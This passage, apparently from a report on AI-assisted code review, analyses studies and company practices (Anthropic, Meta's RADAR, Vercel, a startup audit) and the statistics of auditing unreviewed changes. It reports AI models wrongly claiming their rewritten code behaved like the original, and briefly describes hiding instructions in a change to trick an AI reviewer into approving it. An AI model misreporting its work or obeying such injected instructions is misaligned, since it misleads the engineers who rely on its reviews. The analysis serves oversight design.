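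*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) measured how often models miss their own errors. Models modernised old code, and the researchers then asked each model whether its new version behaved like the original. In 262 cases it didn't, but the model said it did in 83 of them (32%). Five models missed almost none of their errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%.

A model's skill at writing code didn't predict its skill at reviewing it. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65% of cases but caught every error as a reviewer, while another changed it in 42% of cases and caught none. A company therefore has to test a model as a reviewer, and include correct code in the test, because a model that rejected everything would also catch every error.

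*Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviews its own work better in a new session, where it sees only the finished product and not the conversation in which it made it. Reviewing twice in the original session was not clearly better than reviewing once. A new session removes the earlier reasoning that might sway the reviewer, but the model still has the same training and may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

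A different model should help more, although its errors aren't independent either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of all their distinct findings that appeared in both. Reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so even a repeat review turned up some new findings. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so this problem may not fade as models improve.

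In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who writes as paddo reports on 51 reviews in which a model from another company examined a change Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund counted twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews. Claude also decided which findings were correct. A second Claude review would have been a useful comparison, because any second review might have found some of these bugs. Still, a company can easily try a second model and count the additional bugs it finds.

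### Review at Anthropic

Anthropic has moved unusually far towards machine review. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. A chart reproduced in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The 30,000 figure is therefore probably closer to the busiest days than to the monthly average. Reading 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or a full day's work for more than 300 people.

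In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, describes Claude as the main author and reviewer of the company's code. Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of the process, but it covers Claude Code, which has its own codebase and isn't part of the 30,000.

For each Claude Code change, agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate AI review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always require a person's approval. According to paddo, these include billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control automated checks. Paddo also reports that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

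One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer and keeps a new prompt or model only if it improves the score.

From June to September, the number of merged Claude Code changes more than doubled, and the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The falling share is evidence that quality didn't collapse, but only weak evidence that the review process improved it. Anthropic also released better models in those months, September's changes had less time to cause trouble, and a larger proportion of small, safe changes would also lower the share.

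### Whether people still need to read the code

Wang and colleagues make a strong case for relying mainly on machines. They argue that companies should ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it, rather than whether a person read the code. An AI reviewer can examine every line of every change, run the code and search the whole codebase. A company can also test it against every recorded incident and keep the changes that improve it, which is much harder with people. Human reviewers found only 35% of the planted defects in the large changes of the earlier experiment. If the realistic alternative is a tired engineer who skims 1,000 lines and approves them, the AI reviewer may well be better.

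The best argument for requiring a human reviewer is that someone has to decide whether the request itself makes sense. The agent in the session-length example did what the engineer asked. A person from another team may also question an assumption that two copies of a model share. Review also spreads knowledge, which Wang and colleagues themselves count as one of its two purposes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase. That may be fine day to day, but during an incident someone has to judge whether the AI's explanation is right.

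Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee any of this. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. A rule that produces such approvals takes reviewers' time and adds little protection.

The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, since Anthropic still has people review its riskiest code and few companies can have a specialist read everything. The evidence supports having AI review nearly all changes first, preferably before submission and in a fresh session. But nobody has shown that AI reviewers catch what a specialist would in changes to login or payments, so the evidence doesn't yet support removing the specialist from those reviews.

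A company could test this on its own code. It would mix past changes that caused incidents with harmless ones, then have the AI reviewer and specialists who don't remember the changes each review the whole set. The share of harmful changes that only the specialists catch estimates *d*, the term in the earlier formula for what their review adds. The test is somewhat biased against people, because the original human reviewers had already missed every one of the harmful changes. But if *d* turns out to be close to zero for interface changes and 40% for login changes, the company knows its specialists should spend their time on login changes.

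## Approving low-risk changes without human review

One way to give specialists more time for login changes is to let the safest changes merge without human review. Such automatic approval is still very rare on public GitHub. *Collaborator or Assistant* (2026) found only 54 merges authorised by automation, or 0.07% of those it examined. Some companies use automatic approval far more, and Meta has published the most detailed account.

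In May 2026, Adams and colleagues described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), Meta's system for automatically reviewing and merging low-risk changes. Changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51% in one year, in addition to the 105.9% growth in the length of human-merged changes mentioned earlier. If all changes lengthened as much as the human-merged ones, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines (1.51 × 2.059). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review.

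### Different rules for different sources

RADAR first sorts changes by where they came from.

| | Fixed transformation | AI-generated change | Human-written change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta vets in advance | The program that makes the edits | The runbook (prepared prompt) or the settings of the AI tool | The author's role and experience |
| Risk threshold | None | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Safest 5% by default |
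| AI review of each change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human review if all checks pass | None | None | Deferred or waived |

A fixed transformation is a program that makes one precisely specified edit wherever it applies, such as renaming a function. Engineers can review the program once because it does the same thing in every file. Spotify has merged changes like this without review for years. Its tool created more than 270,000 changes in 2022, and 77% of them merged automatically. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the total has since passed 2.5 million merged changes, most of them with no person involved. Spotify doesn't give revert or incident rates for these changes, so the numbers show that the practice is workable at scale but not how safe it is.

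Spotify now also uses a coding agent for complicated edits because fixed programs fail on unusual code. An agent may handle the thousandth file differently from the first, so approving its instructions once isn't enough. RADAR therefore checks each AI-generated change separately.

Meta's stricter threshold for people than for agents makes sense because a trusted runbook repeats a narrow job and has a track record, while a person's next change could be anything. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the "human-written" category also includes work that people did with AI. If the engineer in the login example submitted the agent's session-length change herself, the rules for human-written changes would probably apply.

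### One change through RADAR

Suppose a runbook tells an agent to delete functions that nothing uses, and the agent submits a change that removes one. The change has to pass these checks:

1. The runbook must have the clean 60-day record described earlier and must not be on a blocklist. Meta blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes those with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents can't alter the test infrastructure unseen.
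2. The change must not touch open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules, or code that requires additional reviews.
3. The runbook must not have reached its daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
4. The risk score must be below the threshold.
5. An AI reviewer must put every edit in a safe category, such as formatting, logging or removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security flaw or a major restructuring disqualifies the change.
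6. The change must pass automated validation.

RADAR then waits for a set period before merging, during which a person can still reject the change. If the change fails a check, it goes to a human reviewer.

Some of these protections are weaker than they sound. The delay helps only if somebody looks at the change in that time. A cap limits the damage from a bad prompt if it is set at 10, but hardly at all if it is set at 2,000. A confidence of 8 out of 10 is the model's own rating and doesn't mean 80% of such changes are safe. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with that rating prove faulty.

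*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. RADAR uses several kinds, including the runbook's history, tests, and a risk score that Meta trained on real incidents. This is a much better design than asking a second model for its opinion. But these checks can all miss a type of harm that has never caused a recorded incident and that no test covers.

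The session-length change would probably not qualify for automatic approval, because a new time limit isn't a safe edit like formatting and the change is unlikely to be among the safest 5%. RADAR would then send it to a person, and if that person were the platform engineer from the original example, she would approve it anyway. Automatic approval frees up specialists' time, but the company still has to send them the right changes.

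### Deferring review and waiving it

Meta's P5, P20 and P50 thresholds let through the safest 5%, 20% and 50% of changes. At a company with 600 changes a week, that would be 30, 120 and 300 changes, before any other check. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds. One organisation effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

For human-written changes, RADAR has two levels of approval. A change that passes "verification" can merge immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead.

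Deferring reviews lets changes ship without waiting, but 100 deferred half-hour reviews still take 50 hours. Reviewers may also be slower to do them, because no author is waiting for an answer. Somebody still learns about the code, though, and a reviewer who spots the session-length problem on Thursday can limit a thief to a few days of access. Deferral makes little sense for a change that deletes customer records, because the records would be gone before anyone reviewed it.

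Waiving human review saves 50 hours, but if the automated checks miss a problem, no one is assigned to look for it.

### What Meta's results show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%), peaking at more than 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that its changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

The denominator for these rates is all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes it merged, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would still be only about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

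The larger problem is that RADAR selects safe changes. In the 2023 data used to test Meta's risk score, the half of changes that the best model rated safest caused 35 incidents, while the other half caused 270. The safer half therefore had about an eighth of the other half's incident rate when people still reviewed changes as usual. RADAR adds exclusions, track records and an AI reviewer, so its changes should be safer still. Removing safe changes also raises the incident rate of the comparison group. In the 2023 data, the rate was 0.17% for all changes and 0.30% for the riskier half.

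The results therefore show that RADAR is good at finding changes that rarely cause incidents, but not how many incidents human review of those changes would have prevented.

Adams and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote. They say that domain experts examined all the incidents and that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would have missed them all. This is useful evidence, especially since flaws usually look more obvious in hindsight. But it probably covers only a few incidents. At one fiftieth of the 2023 rate, 535,290 changes would cause about 18. Even if the experts judged all 18 correctly, reviewers might still catch up to about 15% of such incidents in the long run. The experts' check also doesn't cover harm that never became an incident.

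Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. RADAR's approval rate then rose to 60.31%, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate. The change was not randomised, and Adams and colleagues note that the models, the validation rules and the set of approved sources may have changed at about the same time.

They conclude that the looser threshold did not make merging less safe. However, the revert and incident rates they cite cover all 535,290 changes, including those from before the threshold was loosened. If the newly admitted changes were a tenth of the total and three times as likely as the rest to cause incidents, the overall incident rate would rise by only 20%, or about three or four extra incidents, which would be hard to notice. Meta could check this by reporting separate rates for changes between the two thresholds.

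The paper also reports an "over 330% reduction" in the median time to close a change, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. If it means that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. The time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Adams and colleagues don't give the full statistical model, and the kind of change RADAR approves might have been quicker to review anyway.

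Adams and colleagues say a network analysis found the trade-off between efficiency and the spread of knowledge to be "currently favorable". They don't report the analysis's method or results, so the finding should carry little weight. They do acknowledge other limits. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident or revert a harmless change as a precaution, and investigators may blame the wrong change when several merge close together.

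### Two other companies

A fairer comparison would look at low-risk changes with and without human review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, comes close to this. Vercel has a language model label each change to its largest codebase as low or high risk. Low-risk changes can merge without review, but engineers can still ask for one. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

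Vercel describes these revert rates as the same, but two reverts are too few to tell. If the true rates were equal, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The true rate for unreviewed changes could also be as high as 0.6%, compared with the 0.39% observed for reviewed ones. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have requested review for the ones that worried them.

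Vercel has better evidence that its reviews weren't accomplishing much. Before the experiment, reviewers approved more than half of all changes without commenting. Only one release caused an incident during the experiment, and it contained a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

Automatic approval also seems to have shifted attention to riskier work. Reviewers went from reviewing 13 changes a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though the model's posted warnings, and not just the extra time, may have prompted some of those comments. The figures are still useful because the main purpose of automatic approval is to free reviewers to find more problems in risky changes, and Meta's paper has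 no comparable figures.

Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes as high-risk, so about one in 12 could merge without human review unless another rule sends it to a reviewer. Vercel always requires human review for changes to some parts of the code and for changes to 100 or more files. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in a change. To guard against this, Vercel removes invisible characters and never automatically approves changes by untrusted authors. It says that, at worst, a successful attack would get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a harmful change labelled low-risk.

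Evidence from another company suggests that automation can also replace useful reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 changes at a mid-sized software company that moved much of its review to AI and later introduced automatic approval. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Most of that drop was in reviews with written comments, which fell from about 39% to 21% of changes, while silent approvals by people stayed at about 50%.

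The company's revert rate stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems. Automatic approval also began late in the study, so most of the data reflect the shift to AI review rather than the effect of merging changes without human review.

### A randomised comparison

Meta could learn much more by randomly choosing half of the changes that RADAR is ready to merge and sending them to human reviewers first, while merging the other half as usual. The reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR had approved a change, or they might approve it without much thought. Investigators would then follow both groups of changes for several months and judge any harm without knowing which group a change came from.

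Paraspatki and colleagues have already run a randomised trial of review at Meta, so the company has the tools to run another. They assigned individual changes by ID number and acknowledge that the same reviewers could work on both groups. In a trial of automatic approval, this overlap could hide the benefit of review. If a reviewer found a mistake in a runbook and stopped all its changes, she would also protect the unreviewed half. Meta should therefore assign each runbook or batch as a whole to one group.

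Incidents are so rare among these changes that the trial would have to be very large. Suppose the reviewed group has 3.4 incidents per 100,000 changes, one fiftieth of the 2023 rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate in the unreviewed group, the trial would need about 680,000 changes in each group, and more if Meta randomised by batch. At five minutes per change, reviewers would spend almost 57,000 hours on the reviewed group.

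Reverts are a more practical measure. With a revert rate of 0.4%, close to that of Vercel's reviewed low-risk changes, the same calculation gives about 6,000 changes per group and 500 hours of review. The trial should also count the serious defects that reviewers stop before merging, because these directly measure what the company loses by waiving review. Meta could test the looser threshold at the same time by including changes from the 25th to the 50th percentile as a separate group.

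### What smaller organisations may lack

Whether to waive a review depends on the expected loss that the review would prevent, *p* × *L* × *d* in the earlier formula. Suppose the probability of a serious defect (*p*) is 0.0034%, as in the trial example, the loss (*L*) is $200,000, and the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching what other checks miss (*d*). Waiving the review is sensible in this case because it would prevent only about $2 of expected loss, while five minutes of an engineer's time costs $12.50 at $150 an hour.

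At a company with weaker tests, *p* might be ten times as high. The review would then prevent about $20 of loss and be worth doing. If the company also released every change to all customers at once and took hours to revert a bad one, the loss might triple, and the review would prevent about $61. A change that is a good candidate for automatic approval at Meta can therefore be worth reviewing at a smaller company.

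Spotify uses several safeguards when it merges automated changes without human review. It merges them only during the owning team's working hours, so that someone is available if a change fails. Another system then monitors deployments and alerts the people who made the automated change if one fails. For riskier updates, Spotify starts with less critical systems and continues only if enough of those stay healthy. It introduced this gradual process partly because tests were not enough for its data-processing jobs, where a bad change can corrupt data without causing an error.

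A small company can copy some of this cheaply. Vercel pays about $51 a week for its risk labels. It spent about three weeks checking them before engineers relied on them, and decided in advance to stop the experiment if reverts or rollbacks tripled. A small company can't easily copy Meta's risk score, which was trained on nearly 2,000 changes that had caused incidents. It will also be slow to find out whether its own policy is safe. A team that automatically merges 20 changes a week needs five weeks to reach 100, and even if it has reverted none of them, the true revert rate could still be about 3%.

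## Finding missed reviews and missed defects

A revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed. To look for the rest, a company first needs to know which changes a person has read. Published figures for the share of agent-written changes that no person reviewed range from about 12% to 84%, mostly because researchers count different things.

### How many agent-written changes a person reviews

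The lowest figure comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which includes a study of 2,860 public GitHub projects with both agent-written and human-written changes. In mid-2025, these projects merged more than half of their agent-written changes without any recorded human review. By February 2026, that share fell to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human-written changes. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less as they gain experience. Both findings can be true, because a project can review more of its changes while each reviewer looks less closely.

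The unreviewed share also depends on the kind of change. Among projects that merged some changes without review, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructurings and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the shares ranged only from 8% to 14%. Projects seem to skip reviewing changes they consider safe. That is sensible for restructuring that good tests cover, but less so for tests, because a bad test weakens the evidence for every later change it checks.

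The same study also reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent-written changes and 30.5% of its human-written ones without human review. These figures are higher than the 12% and 14% because they give every project equal weight and cover the whole period, including the months when most agent-written changes went unreviewed. The 12% is a pooled rate for all the changes from one month, so large projects dominate it. Suppose one project merges 900 changes, 45 of them unreviewed, and another merges 100, 60 of them unreviewed. The pooled rate is 10.5%, but the average of the two projects' rates (5% and 60%) is 32.5%. The pooled rate is the better guide to how much code is merged without review.

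The review rate also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the average project, someone other than the developer who submitted the change helped review 25.4% of agent-written changes, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. For another 40.1% of agent-written changes, that developer was the only person involved. The share of agent-written changes with an independent reviewer is therefore 65.5% if the agent counts as the author, but 25.4% if it counts as the developer's tool, because she was then checking her own work. The stricter count seems better for finding mistakes like the session-length change, because the engineer who asked for 12-hour sessions is unlikely to question them.

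Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the AIDev dataset described earlier. Of 33,596 agent-written changes in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 38.6% had a recorded review. Of the 9,616 agent-written changes in projects that also had human-written changes in the data, 71.1% had a recorded review, but AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of those reviewed. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the 9,616, almost the same as the 30.8% for human-written changes in the same projects.

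However, about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. The remaining comments include short ones such as "thanks", so even 30.1% is too high an estimate of how often somebody evaluated the code in writing.

Counting only comments could understate how often somebody read a change. Duma and colleagues counted a change as unreviewed if nobody commented, even if a person had approved it. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without commenting. A maintainer can also read the code on her own computer and merge it without writing anything.

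Comments don't show whether review improved the code either. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent-written changes from projects with at least 500 stars. In 79.1% of them, they saw no sign that a reviewer had edited the code or that a reviewer's feedback had led to a revision. Reviewers had visibly shaped 15.4%, and the rest were unclear. The 79.1% doesn't measure neglect, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong prompts no revision. The team tried to exclude changes without human comments, but its filter removed only 11% of the original set. Duma and colleagues found low participation, so many changes without comments probably remained.

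*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) shows that the rate of silent merges, defined as merges with no outside comments or review rounds, varies widely between datasets. In a version of AIDev, 79.3% of agent-written changes merged silently, compared with 49.0% in MOSAIC-3M.

| Measure | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without human review, all changes pooled, early 2026 (*3100 Opinions*) | about 12% | about 14% |
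| Merged without human review, average project, whole period (*3100 Opinions*) | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| No person commented, projects with both kinds of change (Duma and colleagues) | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| No person commented, all projects with 100 or more stars (Duma and colleagues) | 84.1% | Not measured |

None of these figures is a good estimate for a private company, whose approval rules may be quite different. A company can count its own approvals, but an approval doesn't always show that a person made a decision.

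### Who approved the change

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analysing loans. Manji leads its engineering team of three. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a firm protects its clients' data, and wanted to show who had approved each change.

Its rule required passing checks and an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version of the code, excluding routine updates by a bot, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji, the technical lead. Manji could identify the agent approvals only by comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which the agent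 software deletes after about 30 days.

The team had intended to work this way. An agent reviewed an engineer's change, confirmed that the checks had passed on the latest version, and submitted the approval. Sometimes Manji made the decision and the agent passed it on, and sometimes he left the decision to the agent, but he didn't record which. A human may therefore have decided some of the 71 merges, but nobody can now establish which ones. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, so two agents may have done all the work that the records attribute to two people.

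The other 192 merges were approved from the two engineers' accounts, and Manji had no transcripts from their computers. One engineer said review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides. This engineer usually reads a good part of a change but not every line. Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. In one case, a test failed in three of five runs on one engineer's computer although the automated checks had passed.

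An approval record can also leave out conditions the reviewer set. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a related problem first. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

The 27% comes from two weeks at one small startup, and the person who studied it also directed most of the agents and manages the two engineers he surveyed. It isn't an estimate for other companies. But the same uncertainty can arise wherever agents work through people's accounts, and a company that hasn't checked can't assume its own figure is zero.

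Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from listed people whose logins no agent can use. His team had not yet tried this. Such an approval would show that a person approved the change, but not what she had read. He also suggests regularly asking reviewers what they examine and what they leave to the tools. If the platform engineer answered that she had compared the session length with the request and checked that the test passed, the company would learn that nobody had considered stolen tokens.

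### Why triage hides its own mistakes

Even perfect records of who read each change would not reveal the defects in the changes nobody read. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this kind of problem, using bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. If a model recommends releasing someone the judge kept in jail, nobody can check whether that recommendation was right.

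In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem while consulting for a lender. The lender's records could show whether a model was right to reject borrowers whom loan officers had accepted, but not whether it was right to accept applicants whom the officers had rejected, because those people never received a loan. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it can arise when doctors determine who has a disease only among patients they selected for a definitive test.

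In triage, a specialist's reading is the closest thing to a definitive test. In the earlier example, a risk score flagged 1,000 of 10,000 changes, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose specialists find ten of those 12. Of the eight harmful changes below the threshold, two cause failures that engineers trace back to them, and nobody discovers the other six. The company then knows of 12 harmful changes, ten of which the score flagged, so the score's recall appears to be 83% when it is actually 60%.

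A scoring model retrained on these records would rate changes like the six with undiscovered faults as safe, so people would read fewer of them and find even fewer of their faults. Labels can also be wrong for changes that specialists do read. If a specialist has a flaw fixed before the merge, the change causes no incident, and unless the company records the flaw, the original draft will be labeled harmless in the training data.

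Even faults that are eventually discovered may take a long time to find. Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019), in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, found delays of up to 11.5 years in ten GitHub projects. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) reports that the median delay was typically around 90 days or less, and that the team considered 90 days a reasonable wait before labelling a change clean. With that wait, in a project with a median delay of 90 days, about half of the eventually discovered faulty changes would first enter the training data as clean.

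Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, measured the effect of such wrong labels in 19 open-source projects with more than 4,000 defects. They trained 15 kinds of model to predict which units of code were defective, once with the labels available at the time and once with labels that included defects discovered later. The incomplete labels significantly reduced every model's recall but not its precision. Leaving out of the training data any units labelled clean in the latest release improved recall by about 30%. Leaving out too many releases made the models worse, because it left them with less and older training data.

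Recording review results can also improve defect prediction. Song, Minku and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, simulated developers who inspect each flagged change immediately and record whether it is faulty. In tests on 14 GitHub projects, this gave significantly better predictions than waiting for faults to appear, provided that the developers labelled enough changes accurately. But the method still treats unflagged changes as clean if no fault appears during the waiting period, so it doesn't reveal faults the model misses.

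A company can't rely on statistical corrections either. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for a biased sample often fail here, even if the records include everything the decision-makers knew. A common adjustment gives extra weight to examined cases that resemble the unexamined ones. If no specialist has ever examined a change to a time limit, the company has no similar case to weight.

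Software has one big advantage over lending. A merged change stays in the codebase's history, so a company can have someone read it later, whereas a lender can't find out whether a loan it never made would have been repaid.

### Estimating what got through

An audit sample is a random selection of merged changes that specialists examine closely to estimate what triage missed. Suppose a share *q* of all the changes contains a serious defect. The probability that *n* randomly selected changes contain none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately

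upper bound = 3 / *n*.

This is a 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a sample with no defects would occur less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who had performed a series of operations without complications.

If auditors find no serious defects in 3,000 randomly selected changes, the upper bound on the share of changes with serious defects is 0.1%. A company with 100,000 such changes could still have up to about 100 with serious defects.

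That bound assumes auditors catch every serious defect. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers not to trust a report of no harm until they have asked how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If auditors catch half of the serious defects, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or about 200 changes. If they catch only 35%, as reviewers did with large changes in the earlier experiment, it rises to about 290 changes.

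A company can estimate its auditors' catch rate by mixing past faulty changes into the sample without identifying them. If auditors catch 20 of 40, the true rate for similar faults is probably between one-third and two-thirds. The catch rate may be close to zero for a flaw that depends on knowledge no auditor has. If the auditors don't know how login tokens work, their audit would provide no evidence about flaws like the one in the session-length change, however many changes they read.

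Audits also take a lot of time. At half an hour each, 3,000 audits would take 1,500 hours, more than a year of review time for the four specialists in the first section. If they audited ten changes a week instead, they would use five of their 24 weekly hours and reach 520 changes in a year. If they found no defects and never missed one, the upper bound would be about 0.6%. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a policy that is failing badly, but far too small to confirm an incident rate as low as the one Meta reports for RADAR.

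The true defect rate is probably well below the upper bound, so treating the bound as a best estimate can lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example of waiving review, a $12.50 review had a 30% chance of catching a $200,000 defect. At a defect rate of 0.1%, each review would prevent an expected loss of $60, so the company would review everything.

A Bayesian estimate combines the sample with a starting assumption about the rate, called a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice. After 3,000 clean audits, the estimated rate is 0.033% with a uniform prior and 0.017% with the Jeffreys prior, both common choices. The review would prevent about $20 of expected loss at the first rate and $10 at the second, so it is worth doing only at the first. The paper recommends basing the prior on existing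 knowledge, which for a company would include its past incidents and audits of similar code.

### Sampling more where mistakes cost more

With a simple random sample, auditors spend most of their time on changes that could do little harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 changes affect login, payments or customer records. The table compares a simple random sample of 3,000 with one that deliberately includes 1,000 of these sensitive changes. It assumes that the auditors make no mistakes and find no problems.

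| | Sensitive changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total merged | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Audited in a simple random sample | 60 | 2,940 |
| Could still have serious defects | 100 | 100 |
| Audited in the weighted sample | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Could still have serious defects | 6 | 147 |

If a defect in a sensitive change costs $500,000 and any other defect costs $5,000, the possible loss falls from about $50 million to under $4 million with the same amount of auditing. But with costs this different, most of these sensitive changes should probably have gone to a specialist before the merge.

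The company has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of defects. Auditors read half of the sensitive changes, so each defect they find there represents two. They read one in 49 of the others, so each defect there represents 49. If they find four defects in the sensitive changes and one in the others, the estimated total is 57 (4 × 2 + 49). Applying the raw rate of five defects in 3,000 audits to all the changes would give an estimate of 167.

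The company must still pick some of the changes to audit at random from all merged changes, including those with the lowest risk scores. If auditors read only changes with high scores or sensitive file names, they won't find the risky changes that have neither. The session-length change, for example, would be among the 98,000 they don't read. The company should also draw the sample after the merge, so that neither authors nor agents know in advance which changes auditors will read.

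When the company retrains its risk score, it should keep audited changes separate from those it assumes are clean. The random audits also give a fairer estimate of recall, because they can find faults that never caused an incident. But a modest sample will contain few faults, so the estimate will be rough at first.

### Tracing related changes

If an audited change has a fault, unread changes may have similar faults. Auditors should look for other changes made from the same prompt or by the same version of the agent, and for similar code elsewhere. They should also check which rule let the change through and what else has passed under it. For example, an auditor who spots the session-length problem should look for other changes that let tokens last longer.

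This is possible only if the company has recorded the prompt, model and approval route for each change. Some of that information may disappear within a month, as Bashi AI's transcripts show.

Reading a few changes from each large batch can also reveal a fault that only some of them share. If a tenth of the changes in a batch are faulty, auditors who read ten have a 65% chance of seeing at least one faulty change (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

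Shared faults also make the 3/*n* formula too optimistic. Suppose the 3,000 audited changes came from only 60 prompts, chosen at random. For mistakes in the prompts, the company has audited 60 independent cases rather than 3,000, and the upper bound is 5% of prompts.

The estimate of the overall fault rate should exclude faults that auditors find by tracing. If one fault in the random sample leads auditors to 40 more, the company has 41 changes to repair, but the sample still contains one fault in 3,000. Adding the 40 would greatly overstate how common such faults are.

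### Comparing ways of finding defects after the merge

Audits, deferred reviews, reverts and incident records find different faults at different times.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred review | Visible faults in every change that somebody reviews | Faults the reviewer doesn't recognise | Hours or days after the merge, or later if a backlog builds up |
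| Audit sample | The rate of visible faults, including those that have caused no trouble | Most individual faults, because auditors read few changes | Days or weeks for one change, months for a useful rate |
| Reverts | Faults that lead engineers to undo the change | Unnoticed faults and those engineers repair with a new change | When somebody notices the problem |
| Incident tracking | Noticed failures serious enough to record | Silent harm and faults that haven't yet caused a failure | Minutes to years after the merge |

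Deferred review is better than an audit for catching one particular fault, such as the session-length problem, because an audit of 3,000 out of 100,000 changes has only a 3% chance of including the change with that fault. But deferred review saves no reviewing time, so it can't cover everything when specialists are overloaded.

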